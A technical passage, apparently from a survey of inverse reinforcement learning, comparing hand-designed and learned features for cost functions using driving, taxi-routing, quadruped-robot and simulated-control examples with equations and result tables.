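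Ho and Ermon don't match the full occupancy measure in large environments because exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting any state-action pair absent from the demonstrations, merely because the data are finite. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the learner couldn't avoid all such pairs, since 30% of its moves go in a random direction. It would keep landing in cells the expert never entered, and the demonstrations don't show which of those cells are worth avoiding.

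## The case for features designed by people

With one feature per state, a linear function can represent any cost over states, but the learner has to estimate each state's cost separately. A short list of features written by someone who knows the task may leave out something that matters, but a few minutes of demonstration can be enough to fit the weights.

Having people design the features is attractive because designers usually know a lot about a task before they see any data. Abbeel and Ng point to biomechanics, where simple costs built by hand often explain complicated behaviour. One of these penalises only jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and researchers have used it to explain how primates move their limbs. Choosing the weights is harder, and Abbeel and Ng write that people often tweak a reward by hand until the robot behaves as they want. After talking to engineers in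 industry and working on several robots themselves, they considered this difficulty a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning. If the designer lists the features and the learner fits the weights, nobody has to tweak the weights by hand.

### Fifteen features for driving

The car in Abbeel and Ng's simulator travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so its cost function needs no feature for speed. The five position features appear in the table below. The other ten features give the distance to the nearest car, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, with 0 meaning a collision. Each distance has its own yes-or-no feature, so the cost can vary with distance in any pattern, including one that favours a particular distance.

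Abbeel and Ng published six of the 15 weights for each driving style. These are reward weights, so higher is better.

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
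| Right lane, nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Most of these match what the demonstrator was doing. In the middle-lane style, he stayed in his lane and drove straight through other cars, and the fitted weights put a large reward on the lane and almost nothing on collisions. The fourth row is harder to interpret. The demonstrator drove on the right verge and came back onto the road to hit cars. Under the six published weights, the right lane is slightly better than the verge even with no car to hit, yet the learned driver spends 73% of its time on the verge. The distance weights missing from the table must account for the difference. Readers can interpret a linear cost, but they need all of its weights to do so.

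### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues got the 22 totals in their taxi model by sorting each stretch of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by the kind of turn. They converted the fitted weights into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so a mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds. On that scale, the model also adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes made of many short roads. Anyone who knows Pittsburgh could check figures like these and dispute any that seem wrong.

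In a second paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same group (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) began by asking people what matters when they choose a route. They showed 21 students seven routes between two familiar places and asked which they would take in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and only six students chose the same route in all six. The taxi drivers rated possible influences on their choice of route from 1 to 5. Accidents and construction scored highest, at about 4.5 and 4.4. Time of day and sporting events both scored about 4.3, and weather scored lowest, at 3.6.

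Ziebart and colleagues then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, which they took from a live traffic service every 15 minutes. They also made copies of the road features, each of which applied only at certain times of day or on certain days. Over 55,725 decisions at junctions, with the destination known, the model predicted the driver's turn correctly 91.0% of the time without the added features and 93.2% with them, a reduction in errors of about a quarter.

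The best rival, at 86.2%, was a Markov model, which predicts the next turn by counting what drivers did before in matching circumstances. Counting gets less accurate as the circumstances get more detailed, because fewer past trips match. In one version, accuracy fell from 85.8% with the last road segment to 79.3% with the last 100. The linear cost avoids this problem because an accident raises the cost of one road, and the route search applies that change to every trip that might have used it.

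The second paper's predicted routes shared 82.6% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 78.8% in the first. The new features may not explain this improvement, because the second paper trained on 80% of the trips and the first on 20%.

### Footholds for a robot dog

LittleDog is a four-legged robot weighing about 3 kilograms, with legs 15 centimetres long, which Boston Dynamics built for a US military research programme on walking over rough ground. Stanford's software first planned a route for the body and then chose footholds along it. Both planners used the same linear cost. Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, call the choice of features crucial and list all 25:

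- Twenty describe the ground around a possible foothold. They come from square patches of four sizes, from 2.5 to 10.5 centimetres across. For each patch there are five numbers: the standard deviation of the heights, the average slope in each of two directions, and the highest and lowest points relative to the centre.
- One records whether the robot would collide with the terrain if it stood there in its default position.
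- One is the distance from the place where the foot would land if all ground were equally good.
- Two describe the triangle formed by the three feet that stay on the ground: its area, and the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it.
- The last is a constant.

The triangle features show how a designer can supply existing knowledge. A robot that moves one leg at a time stays upright as long as its centre of gravity is above the triangle formed by the feet on the ground, so a larger triangle leaves more margin for error. Researchers had known this for decades, but a learner starting from raw foot positions would have had to discover it from the demonstrations.

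Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot to cross rough terrain from only a few demonstrations, using a learning method they described in 2007. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* explains that even an expert struggles to specify a full set of footsteps across difficult terrain. They instead drew one route for the body, watched for bad steps, and clicked on a better foothold in 20 places, which took about ten minutes. With the weights fitted to this advice, the robot crossed the training board in 31 seconds and a much harder test board in 35. With footstep advice alone, it crossed the training board in 33 seconds but needed 46 for the test board, where it took a roundabout route. With route advice alone, it fell on both boards. With no learning, it crossed the training board in 40 seconds and fell on the test board.

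These are single times for two boards, but the official trials were broader. In the programme's second phase, the robot had to average 4.2 centimetres per second over obstacles up to 7.8 centimetres high, on boards the team could try very few times beforehand. It averaged 6.3 centimetres per second, partly because the rest of the software was very good at recovering from slips. It also helped that the features were close to exact, because motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the software had a scanned 3D model of the ground.

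Terrain templates can describe a foothold instead of a list of statistics. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues, working with the same robot, used such templates to learn foothold choices from an expert.

### Why the fitting is easy

Each of the 20 clicks says that one foothold should cost less than every other foothold within reach. Write $s'_j$ for the place the expert clicked on the $j$th occasion and $s''$ for any alternative. Leaving out the similar constraints for the body's route, Kolter and colleagues solve

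$$\min_{w,\;\xi \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \xi_j \quad \text{such that} \quad w\cdot\phi(s'_j) \;\le\; w\cdot\phi(s'') - 1 + \xi_j \;\text{ for every } s''.$$

The expert's foothold must have a lower cost than the alternatives, by a margin of 1. Experts sometimes click in the wrong place, so the slack $\xi_j$ allows a constraint to be violated with a penalty, whose size is set by $\lambda$. The weights enter every constraint linearly, so the problem is convex. A solver can't get stuck in a false optimum, and two people who run it on the same data get the same weights. Maximum-entropy fitting is also convex when actions have certain outcomes, as they do on a road network. If a neural network computes the cost, its parameters no longer enter linearly, and the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex.

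### The design loop

Designers rarely choose the right features at the first attempt. They propose some, fit the weights and see where the robot fails. Another demonstration helps if the weights are wrong, but not if a feature is missing. Suppose that two footholds have identical values for all 25 features, but one is slippery and the expert clicks on the other. The constraint for that pair reduces to $0 \le -1 + \xi_j$, so the slack can't fall below 1 whatever the weights are. The designer has to add a feature or transform an existing one, then fit the weights again.

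Kolter and Ng describe such a process for another part of their system, the planner that moves each foot through the air. They developed many of its constraints over time, in response to particular situations where a simpler version had produced poor plans.

Designers' accounts of effort usually concern the weights rather than the features. Kolter and colleagues spent several weeks trying to hand-tune a controller that picked good footsteps before they turned to learning. None of those attempts did significantly better than the controller learned from ten minutes of data, and many did much worse. That is good evidence against setting weights by hand, but the ten minutes covers only collecting the demonstrations. Someone also had to choose the 25 features, and the weeks of hand-tuning probably helped with that.

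### What goes wrong with feature lists

A common mistake is to use a raw measurement as a feature when people prefer a particular value. Suppose a driver likes to travel at 25 metres per second and dislikes both 20 and 30. If the only feature is the speed $v$, the cost is $wv$. No weight $w$ makes 25 cost less than both 20 and 30, because a positive weight gives 20 the lowest cost of the three, a negative weight gives 30 the lowest, and a weight of zero makes them all equal.

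Adding $v^2$ as a second feature solves the problem, because

$$v^2 - 50v = (v-25)^2 - 625.$$

With a weight of 1 on $v^2$ and −50 on $v$, the cost is −600 at 20, −625 at 25 and −600 at 30.

The fault also shows up in feature matching. A learner that spends half its time at 20 and half at 30 has the same average speed as a driver who holds a steady 25, so it matches the driver perfectly if speed is the only feature. But the square of its speed averages 650, while the driver's averages 625, and the difference of 25 is the variance of the learner's speed. If $v^2$ is also a feature, only a steady 25 matches both averages.

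For the convex class, $v$ and $v^2$ are still not enough, because neither weight can be negative and so the slowest speed always has the lowest cost. The designer can add $-v$, and weights of 1/51 on $v^2$ and 50/51 on $-v$ then make the cost lowest at $v = 25$. Or the designer can supply $(v-25)^2$ directly, but that fixes the preferred speed before anyone has looked at the demonstrations. Either way, driving 5 too fast has the same cost as driving 5 too slow. A driver who worries more about speeding fines needs more flexible features, such as one per speed band, which is how Abbeel and Ng handled distance.

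LittleDog's slope features seem to have the same weakness. If uphill slopes are positive and downhill slopes are negative, no weight on slope can make flat ground the best. The feature list also includes the standard deviation of the heights, which solves the problem because it rises with steepness in either direction.

Missing interactions cause a similar problem. Some drivers like interstates at night and avoid them in the rush hour. A single weight for interstate miles would be a compromise between the two, and wrong at both times. Ziebart and colleagues therefore copied their road features for different times and days. An example trip in their paper has 16 feature totals, and crossing these with five times of day and two kinds of day would give 160. LittleDog's 24 non-constant features have 276 pairwise products, far too many to learn weights for from 20 clicks without a strong penalty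 on the weights. So designers have to guess which interactions matter, and they may guess wrong.

Correlated features harm a cost function's legibility more than its predictions. On Ziebart and colleagues' example trip, the miles are 3.3, 2.0 and 0.3 by road type; 4.0, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 by speed band; and 0.5, 3.3 and 1.8 by number of lanes. Each group adds up to 5.6 because each breaks down the same trip. Adding ten seconds a mile to every road type and subtracting ten seconds a mile from every speed band therefore leaves the cost of every route unchanged. Only the differences between costs within a group are meaningful, so a reader can't take the cost for highways at face value.

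LittleDog's features overlap less exactly, but they are measured over nested patches of ground. If two patches always have the same roughness on the training board, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well, and the penalty on the length of $w$ selects the even split. That choice may prove wrong on a new board where the two differ. Kolter and Ng could see that the learned cost favoured flat areas over the edges of cliffs, but they found its precise trade-offs difficult to evaluate except by how the robot performed. Hand-designed costs are easy to inspect when they use a handful of distinct features in familiar units, like seconds per turn, but a cost with 25 overlapping terrain statistics mostly has to be inspected by running the robot.

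Irrelevant features increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. In a grid test, Abbeel and Ng found that the learner needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which features had non-zero weights. A designer who lists everything that might matter will therefore need more demonstrations, and selecting features from that list automatically is one way to reduce that number.

Leaving out relevant features is the most serious fault, and good designers do it knowingly. The taxi drivers rated sporting events above weather, but Ziebart and colleagues don't describe adding features for either. To account for what they had missed, they gave each road segment its own feature, so that its cost could differ from what its type, speed and lanes implied. There were more than 300,000 segments, and the researchers warn that a model with enough features can reproduce the training trips exactly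 and overfit. A penalty on squared weights keeps the segment-specific weights small. These weights can reflect the fact that drivers avoid a street but not the reason, and they are no help in a city where nobody has collected data.

Another response is to represent the missing features with an error term. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) defines the reward as a function of observable features plus an error term for features known only to the driver. Drivers choose the best route for themselves, but their choices look random to an observer who can't measure everything they care about. This is a more natural explanation than assuming that drivers choose partly by chance. But an error term is safest when the missing feature is unrelated to the measured ones. If drivers avoid local streets because of speed bumps, and the data don't record speed bumps, the learned weight on local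 streets will include the dislike of bumps, and the model will also penalize local streets that have none.

### Does a flexible cost save the work?

Defenders of hand-designed features argue that a designer who responds to these faults by letting a large model learn the cost instead still has to choose the network's architecture, decide how to regularise it and collect enough data to cover the cases that a feature would have covered. The point about regularisation has mathematical support, because IRL with no restriction on the cost reproduces the demonstrations exactly, including their gaps. Anyone who drops the features must therefore restrict the cost in some other way.

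Still, the reply is weaker than it seems. One network design may serve for many tasks, whereas LittleDog's support triangle is useless for a taxi. A badly chosen regulariser also doesn't usually prevent the learned cost from depending on pedestrians, as a missing feature can. The better argument for hand-designed features is that their assumptions are explicit, so a designer can show the list to a taxi driver and ask what's missing.

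### Starting from a guess at the cost

There is also a middle course, in which the designer's knowledge becomes a starting point that the demonstrations can overrule. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, extend the 2021 method of Kamoutsi and colleagues in this direction. Inverse optimisation means working back from a decision to the objective that would make it the best one. The designer supplies a complete guess $\hat c$, with a value for every state-action pair, and the method looks for a cost function that is close to the guess and also makes sense of the expert:

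$$\min_{c}\; \alpha\,\|c - \hat c\|_2^2 \;+\; \eta^c(\pi_E) - \min_\pi \eta^c(\pi).$$

Every entry of $c$ must lie between −1 and 1. The last two terms measure how much worse the expert does than the best possible policy under $c$. The parameter $\alpha$ reflects how much the designer trusts the guess compared with the expert. The problem is convex, like the fits above, but it doesn't require a list of features.

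This is Ho and Ermon's formula for IRL without the entropy term and with the regulariser $\psi(c) = \alpha\|c-\hat c\|_2^2$, so their result shows what the apprentice ends up doing. As long as no entry of $c$ hits its limit, working out the conjugate gives a policy that minimises

$$(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})\cdot \hat c \;+\; \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\|\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the apprentice's excess cost under the guess, and the second is a penalty for behaving differently from the expert. With a small $\alpha$ the apprentice copies the expert, and with a large one it optimises the guess. The learned cost is

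$$c = \hat c + \frac{\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}}{2\alpha},$$

so it departs from the guess only where the apprentice and the expert visit a state-action pair at different rates. Where neither of them goes, the guess stands. Features spread evidence from one situation to similar ones, and this method doesn't, so in unfamiliar situations everything depends on the designer.

Junca and Leiva's main example is a shop that can hold 15 items, with demand averaging 10 per period. Its cost is linear in three hand-chosen features: 3 for each item ordered, 0.5 for each item in stock after ordering, and −15 for each expected sale. The best policy is to restock to 14. Their expert wrongly believes ordering costs 5 and storage 8, and so keeps too little stock. The designer guesses 4, 2 and −14 for the three weights. Junca and Leiva insist that the guess come from outside information, such as market prices,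 because a guess inferred from the expert's behaviour would add no information to the demonstrations.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the apprentice's policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two items. The recovered costs were 3.4, 2.3 and −14.1. The ordering cost had moved from the guess towards the truth, while the storage cost had moved away from the truth, towards the expert's mistake. The policy is better than one would expect from those costs. A standard stock calculation gives a restocking level of 12 under the guessed costs and 7 under the expert's. The apprentice restocks to 14, which is hard to explain as a compromise between the two, and the approximate solver may be partly responsible.

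Junca and Leiva also compared their method, with $\alpha$ set to zero, against a version restricted to weighted averages of the three correct features. The restricted version settled on its weights faster. The two performed about equally well in small problems, but the unrestricted version did better as the shop grew. The features can't be at fault, because the true cost was in the restricted class and the expert was optimal. Junca and Leiva suggest that the restricted version was too rigid to handle the solver's random errors.

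Junca and Leiva present the freedom from feature design as a major advantage, and note that a user with no prior belief can set $\alpha$ to zero. With $\alpha$ at zero, however, a cost of zero everywhere is again a perfect solution. The guess rules out this solution, but someone has to produce a guess for every state and action. In their grid-world test, a guess that marked only half of the obstacles and half of the goals still brought the learned cost closer to the true one. With too large an $\alpha$, though, the method could miss obstacles that the guess had left out. They leave open how to choose $\alpha$ and how to build a good guess for a complex real problem.

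## The case for building features from the demonstrations

A hand-made list of features and a hand-made guess at the cost function both depend on what the designer thinks of in advance. Several research groups have tried to derive the features from the demonstrations instead. The designer supplies basic inputs, such as sensor readings or simple yes-or-no tests, and an algorithm combines them into features that explain what the expert did. These groups want a cost function compact enough to fit from a modest amount of data, and sometimes compact enough for a person to read.

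Building features from the demonstrations is most attractive when ingredients interact. Suppose a driver speeds everywhere except near police cars. As with closeness and speed earlier, separate features for "near police" and "fast" cannot reproduce this habit, but adding a third feature that is 1 only when both hold makes it possible. Designers have to guess such combinations in advance, whereas the methods below search for them.

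### Growing features with a tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called FIRL. It needs a list of component features, which are simple tests such as "a police car is within two car lengths". It starts with no features of its own and alternates between two steps:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
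2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states by one test at a time, and the algorithm keeps it as small as it can without contradicting the expert's behaviour. Each leaf becomes a new feature, equal to 1 for the states that land in it and 0 for the rest.

The first step lets the reward differ from what the current features can express where the demonstrations require it, and the second step looks for tests that explain the differences. For the driver above, the tree might split first on whether police are near and then on speed, and the leaf for "near police and fast" would be the missing feature.

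Each leaf is a conjunction of tests, so a person can read it. The cost is linear in the leaves, so everything in the earlier sections about linear classes still applies once the tree is fixed. However, each state lands in exactly one leaf, so some simple rewards take many leaves to represent. If five unrelated yes-or-no conditions each add their own penalty, a weighted sum needs five features, but a tree may need 32 leaves.

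### Raising the cost where the planner goes

A second family of methods builds features from a planner's mistakes. It began with maximum-margin planning (MMP), which fits the weights of a linear cost so that each demonstrated path is cheaper than any alternative by a margin, much like Kolter and colleagues' constraints on footholds. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, called the linear cost arguably the most restrictive assumption in that framework. Their extension, MMPBoost, repeats five steps:

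1. Fit the weights of the current features. Then lower the cost of every cell off the expert's path, so that the expert's path has to win by a margin.
2. Run the planner to find the cheapest path on the altered map.
3. Label the raw measurements along the planner's path $+1$ and those along the expert's path $-1$.
4. Train a classifier to separate the two groups.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

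The new feature is high on ground like the planner's route and low on ground like the expert's, so giving it a positive weight corrects the planner's mistake. Because the classifier uses measurements rather than locations, the correction also applies to similar ground that neither path crossed.

A later family of algorithms by the same group, LEARCH, puts the correction into the cost more directly. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, fit a function $h$ to the same kind of labels and update the cost of a point with measurements $x$ by

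$$c_{\text{new}}(x) = c(x)\, e^{\eta h(x)},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. At $\eta = 0.1$, a value of $+1$ raises the cost by about 10.5% and a value of $-1$ lowers it by about 9.5%. The cost can never reach zero or become negative, which matters because common route planners such as A* require positive costs. But the weighted sum of learned functions is now the *logarithm* of the cost. This takes LEARCH outside the linear class, and Ratliff and colleagues accordingly abandon feature matching. They judge a learned path by how far it strays from the expert's.

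The first test of MMPBoost used overhead photographs. A person drew good paths between pairs of points, and the only inputs were the grayscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear MMP assigned nearly the same cost to the whole map, so its planner chose straight lines. MMPBoost planned human-like routes in a region it had not trained on, and its first learned feature was largely a road detector. It also beat a version of linear MMP that had extra features people had engineered for these images. This is good evidence that useful features can be learned from inputs that look poor, although the held-out region resembled the training region.

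In the second test, an experienced operator drove a large robot over several kilometres of rough country by remote control. Ratliff and colleagues split the log into 301 examples, each covering the ground within 10 metres of the robot. They compared MMPBoost with the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field trials. After a few rounds, the learned cost had a clearly lower average loss. In one example, the engineered system planned a route through dense woods, while the learned one kept to a narrow path as the operator had. The comparison has two weaknesses. The learner used the engineers' own feature maps, so its results depended on much of their work, and the reported losses appear to come from the 301 examples it trained on.

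LEARCH has been used far more on real machines. Ratliff and colleagues applied it to walking, grasping and outdoor navigation, including hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain.

### Trees against boosting on a highway

Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with the boosted method on a simulated highway with three lanes and speeds from 1 to 4. The "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drove fast but not near police. Many of the available tests had nothing to do with either habit. These are the results for the lawful expert:

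| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Results for the outlaw were similar. FIRL mispredicted only about four percentage points fewer actions than MMP, but the two drove very differently, with MMP slowing to a crawl after a short distance. Average speed can also mislead, since the version of MMPBoost that started from a relevant speed feature matched the expert's average to three decimal places but still sometimes sped in the right lane.

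Ordinary MMPBoost did no better than MMP because it cannot discard irrelevant inputs. Its classifier uses only the expert's path and the planner's path, and with enough inputs, some irrelevant one will separate the two by chance. FIRL's first step covers every state, so it accounts for a new feature's effects outside those paths. Levine and colleagues tested MMPBoost on the sort of problem they had designed FIRL for, with many irrelevant binary inputs. Ratliff and colleagues had designed MMPBoost for terrain maps with a few continuous measurements, where it did well.

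### Learning which inputs matter

FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, which people seldom are. It has to explain each slip with another feature. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, addressed this in 2011 with a method called GPIRL. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that makes the outputs at similar inputs similar. A function called a kernel defines similarity, and in GPIRL it is

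$$k(x, x') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big).$$

The algorithm learns a relevance $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each input $x_i$. Suppose two states differ by 2 in distance to the nearest police car and agree on everything else. With $\beta = 1$ and a relevance of 1 for that distance, their similarity is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so they can have quite different rewards. If they instead differ by 2 in distance to the nearest civilian car, and the relevance of that distance is 0.01, their similarity is 0.98 and their rewards must be almost equal.

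The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference points $x_1, \dots, x_m$: the states in the demonstrations, plus some random ones.
2. Propose a reward $u_j$ for each reference point, together with values for $\beta$ and the $\lambda_i$.
3. Extend the rewards to all states by $r(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, k(x, x_j)$, where $\alpha = K^{-1}u$ and $K$ holds the similarities between reference points.
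4. Score the proposal by how probable it makes the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, plus a term that favours simple rewards.
5. Improve the proposal by gradient steps and repeat from step 3.

The formula in step 3 is again a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a bump centred on one reference point, and the learned relevances determine its width in each direction. The maximum-entropy model allows the expert to sometimes take a slightly worse action, so we don't have to add features to explain those mistakes.

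Without a safeguard, step 4 would choose a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, observed outputs constrain the function, but here nobody observes the rewards. If all the rewards and relevances shrink towards zero, the simplicity term grows without limit. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on reference points whose rewards determine each other exactly. They also add a penalty $\sum_i \log(1+\lambda_i)$, which pushes the relevances of irrelevant inputs towards zero. Unlike the fitting problems in the previous section, the whole problem is not convex, and the version for continuous inputs needed several random restarts.

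The main test of GPIRL, objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid of scattered coloured objects. A cell is good if it lies within three cells of colour 1 and two cells of colour 2, bad if it is near colour 1 only, and neutral otherwise. Each object also has an irrelevant inner colour. In the simplest version, the learner's features were either 128 binary tests of distance or four continuous distances. The demonstrations were noisy paths of eight steps, so 16 paths cover at most an eighth of the grid. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 paths, it still did so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, although only colours 1 and 2 affect the reward.

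For every training grid, the experimenters scored the learned reward on four new grids with the objects in different places, and they repeated each test eight times. GPIRL beat FIRL and maximum-entropy IRL on both the training grids and the new ones. FIRL learned an overcomplicated reward that made the noisy expert look optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL could not represent the interaction between the two colours, even with a prior that favoured few non-zero weights.

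The highway results give better evidence about transfer. The expert drove as fast as possible but slowed within two car lengths of police. On the training road, with discrete inputs, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods. It was far better on new roads, because the others had fitted the same behaviour using the wrong inputs. GPIRL did about as well with demonstrations from human drivers as with those generated by a program.

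A linear reward on the given inputs fails in all these tasks, and Levine and colleagues say they chose them for that reason. They would expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well if good linear features were already available.

### Short features that people can read

GPIRL's reward is hard to inspect because it is a sum of bumps around many reference points. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to FIRL's conjunctions but searched for them differently. Their method, BNP-FIRL, puts a prior probability on whole sets of features. Each feature is a conjunction of tests, any of which may be negated. The prior favours sets that use few tests, but it doesn't fix the number of features. A sampler then makes random changes, such as adding a test to a feature or altering a weight, and tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations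 more probable. The final reward is an average over the samples. Several features can apply to one state, so the method doesn't need a separate leaf for every combination.

On a version of objectworld with rewards of 1, $-2$ and 0, BNP-FIRL needed four features where FIRL built 21:

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 but not colour 2 |
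| −7.29 | Near colour 1 but not colour 2, and within nine cells of colour 3 |
| 0.51 | Not within nine cells of colour 3 |

The first two features are the right ones, but the other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. Under the learned weights, a bad cell is 18.8 worse than a neutral one if colour 3 is within nine cells and 11.5 worse if it isn't. A reader who knows the domain could notice this and delete the test for colour 3, which would be much harder with GPIRL.

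Choi and Kim evaluated each learned reward on the grid it was learned on and on ten new grids. BNP-FIRL beat FIRL in every comparison. It matched GPIRL when the expert was optimal and beat it when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time, but did slightly worse than GPIRL on the highway driving task.

They then used 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, on a network of 20,531 road segments. On held-out trips, BNP-FIRL predicted 86.3% of turns and 48.7% of the route by distance. Maximum-entropy IRL, with the simple tests as features, predicted 80.3% and 42.8%. Feature construction explains only part of that gap, because an earlier Bayesian method of theirs, which used the same simple tests without conjunctions, had already reached 85.0% and 46.9%. The conjunctions seem to have added a little over one percentage point on turns and nearly two on routes. They do make sense, though. The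 second-heaviest penalty is for turning while on a highway, except for a soft right, which is how a driver takes an exit.

### Selecting from a list of polynomials

The methods so far start from tests or measurements that somebody thought relevant. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) instead generates candidate features mechanically. If the state consists of $d$ numbers, the candidates are those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of $d + d(d+1)/2$. CartPole, a standard task where a cart balances a pole, has $d = 4$ and therefore 14 candidates.

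Feature matching gives this list a statistical meaning. The covariance matrix of the state is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s) = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\mathsf T}] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[s]^{\mathsf T}.$$

If the learner matches the expert on every candidate, both terms on the right match, so the two distributions of states have the same mean and covariance. This extends the earlier example, in which adding the square of the speed exposed a driver who alternated between 20 and 30. The two distributions can still have different shapes. For example, a speed that is always 20 or 30 can have the same mean and variance as a bell-shaped spread around 25.

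Fitting all the candidates invites spurious correlations, so the method selects a few before it fits any weights:

1. Estimate the density of the expert's states by centring a small Gaussian bump on each recorded state.
2. Add up the log densities along each trajectory, which gives a score for how typical that trajectory is.
3. For each candidate, compute its total along every trajectory and measure how well that total alone predicts the score, using a standard test called the F-statistic.
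4. Keep the best candidates and fit their weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. A feature that belongs in the cost should therefore help predict that probability, which is the reason for step 3.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 200 expert trajectories for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing up to a given height. Higher scores are better:

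| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The squares and products matter, since state variables alone failed on every task. The case for selecting among them rests mostly on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using every candidate gave almost the same score as selecting, although the selected features brought the learner's distribution of states closer to the expert's. The hand-picked features failed on two tasks even after several attempts to improve them, which supports the claim that choosing features is hard even in small problems. That failure is weaker evidence about what a specialist could do, because the people who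 picked these features were also testing their own alternative.

The selection rule drops any feature whose total is the same in every expert trajectory, because a constant total cannot predict anything. For example, if a driver never comes near a pedestrian, a pedestrian feature totals zero on every trip, and the rule drops it. As a result, the better the expert is at avoiding a hazard, the less likely the rule is to keep the feature for it.

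*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the group, partly deals with this, apparently by accident. To reduce overfitting, it mixes in trajectories from a half-trained policy and assigns them low scores, but a poor driver's trips also vary in ways that an expert's don't. The method scores trajectories by their transitions from state to state, which the earlier paper did not use, and adds products of three variables to the candidates. A state of 17 numbers then gives 1,139 candidates, from which the method kept 12 or 16.

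The four tasks used simulated walking robots, with 100 to 150 expert trajectories per task. Two of the baselines, GAIL and AIRL, learn the cost with a neural network, an approach covered in the next section.

| Features or method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 1,222 | 1,157 | 4,923 | 1,681 |
| Hand-made | 975 | 1,233 | 4,991 | 1,095 |
| GAIL | 628 | 872 | 2,186 | −389 |
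| AIRL | 1,289 | 1,856 | 5,264 | −1,189 |
| Selected | 2,110 | 3,108 | 5,514 | 2,236 |
| Expert | 2,901 | 4,242 | 6,806 | 1,970 |

The selected features performed best on all four robots, using 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in each adversarial method's reward network. They fell well short of the expert on three robots, and on Ant the spread between runs was too large to conclude that the learner surpassed the expert. GAIL and AIRL had such poor, negative scores on Ant, even with 150 trajectories, that their settings may have suited the task poorly.

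The short formula also lets a person edit the result. Doubling the weight on HalfCheetah's forward velocity raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered it to 0.09. Other terms are harder to interpret, such as one that multiplies a joint angle by the square of an angular velocity. Neither paper tested a learned reward in a changed environment, since the test runs differed from training only in their starting states. The demonstrations also came from trained programs, not people.

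### Linear costs on learned representations

A list of polynomials is impractical for camera images, where $d$ is the number of pixels. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest first compressing the image with a neural network and then selecting features from the result.

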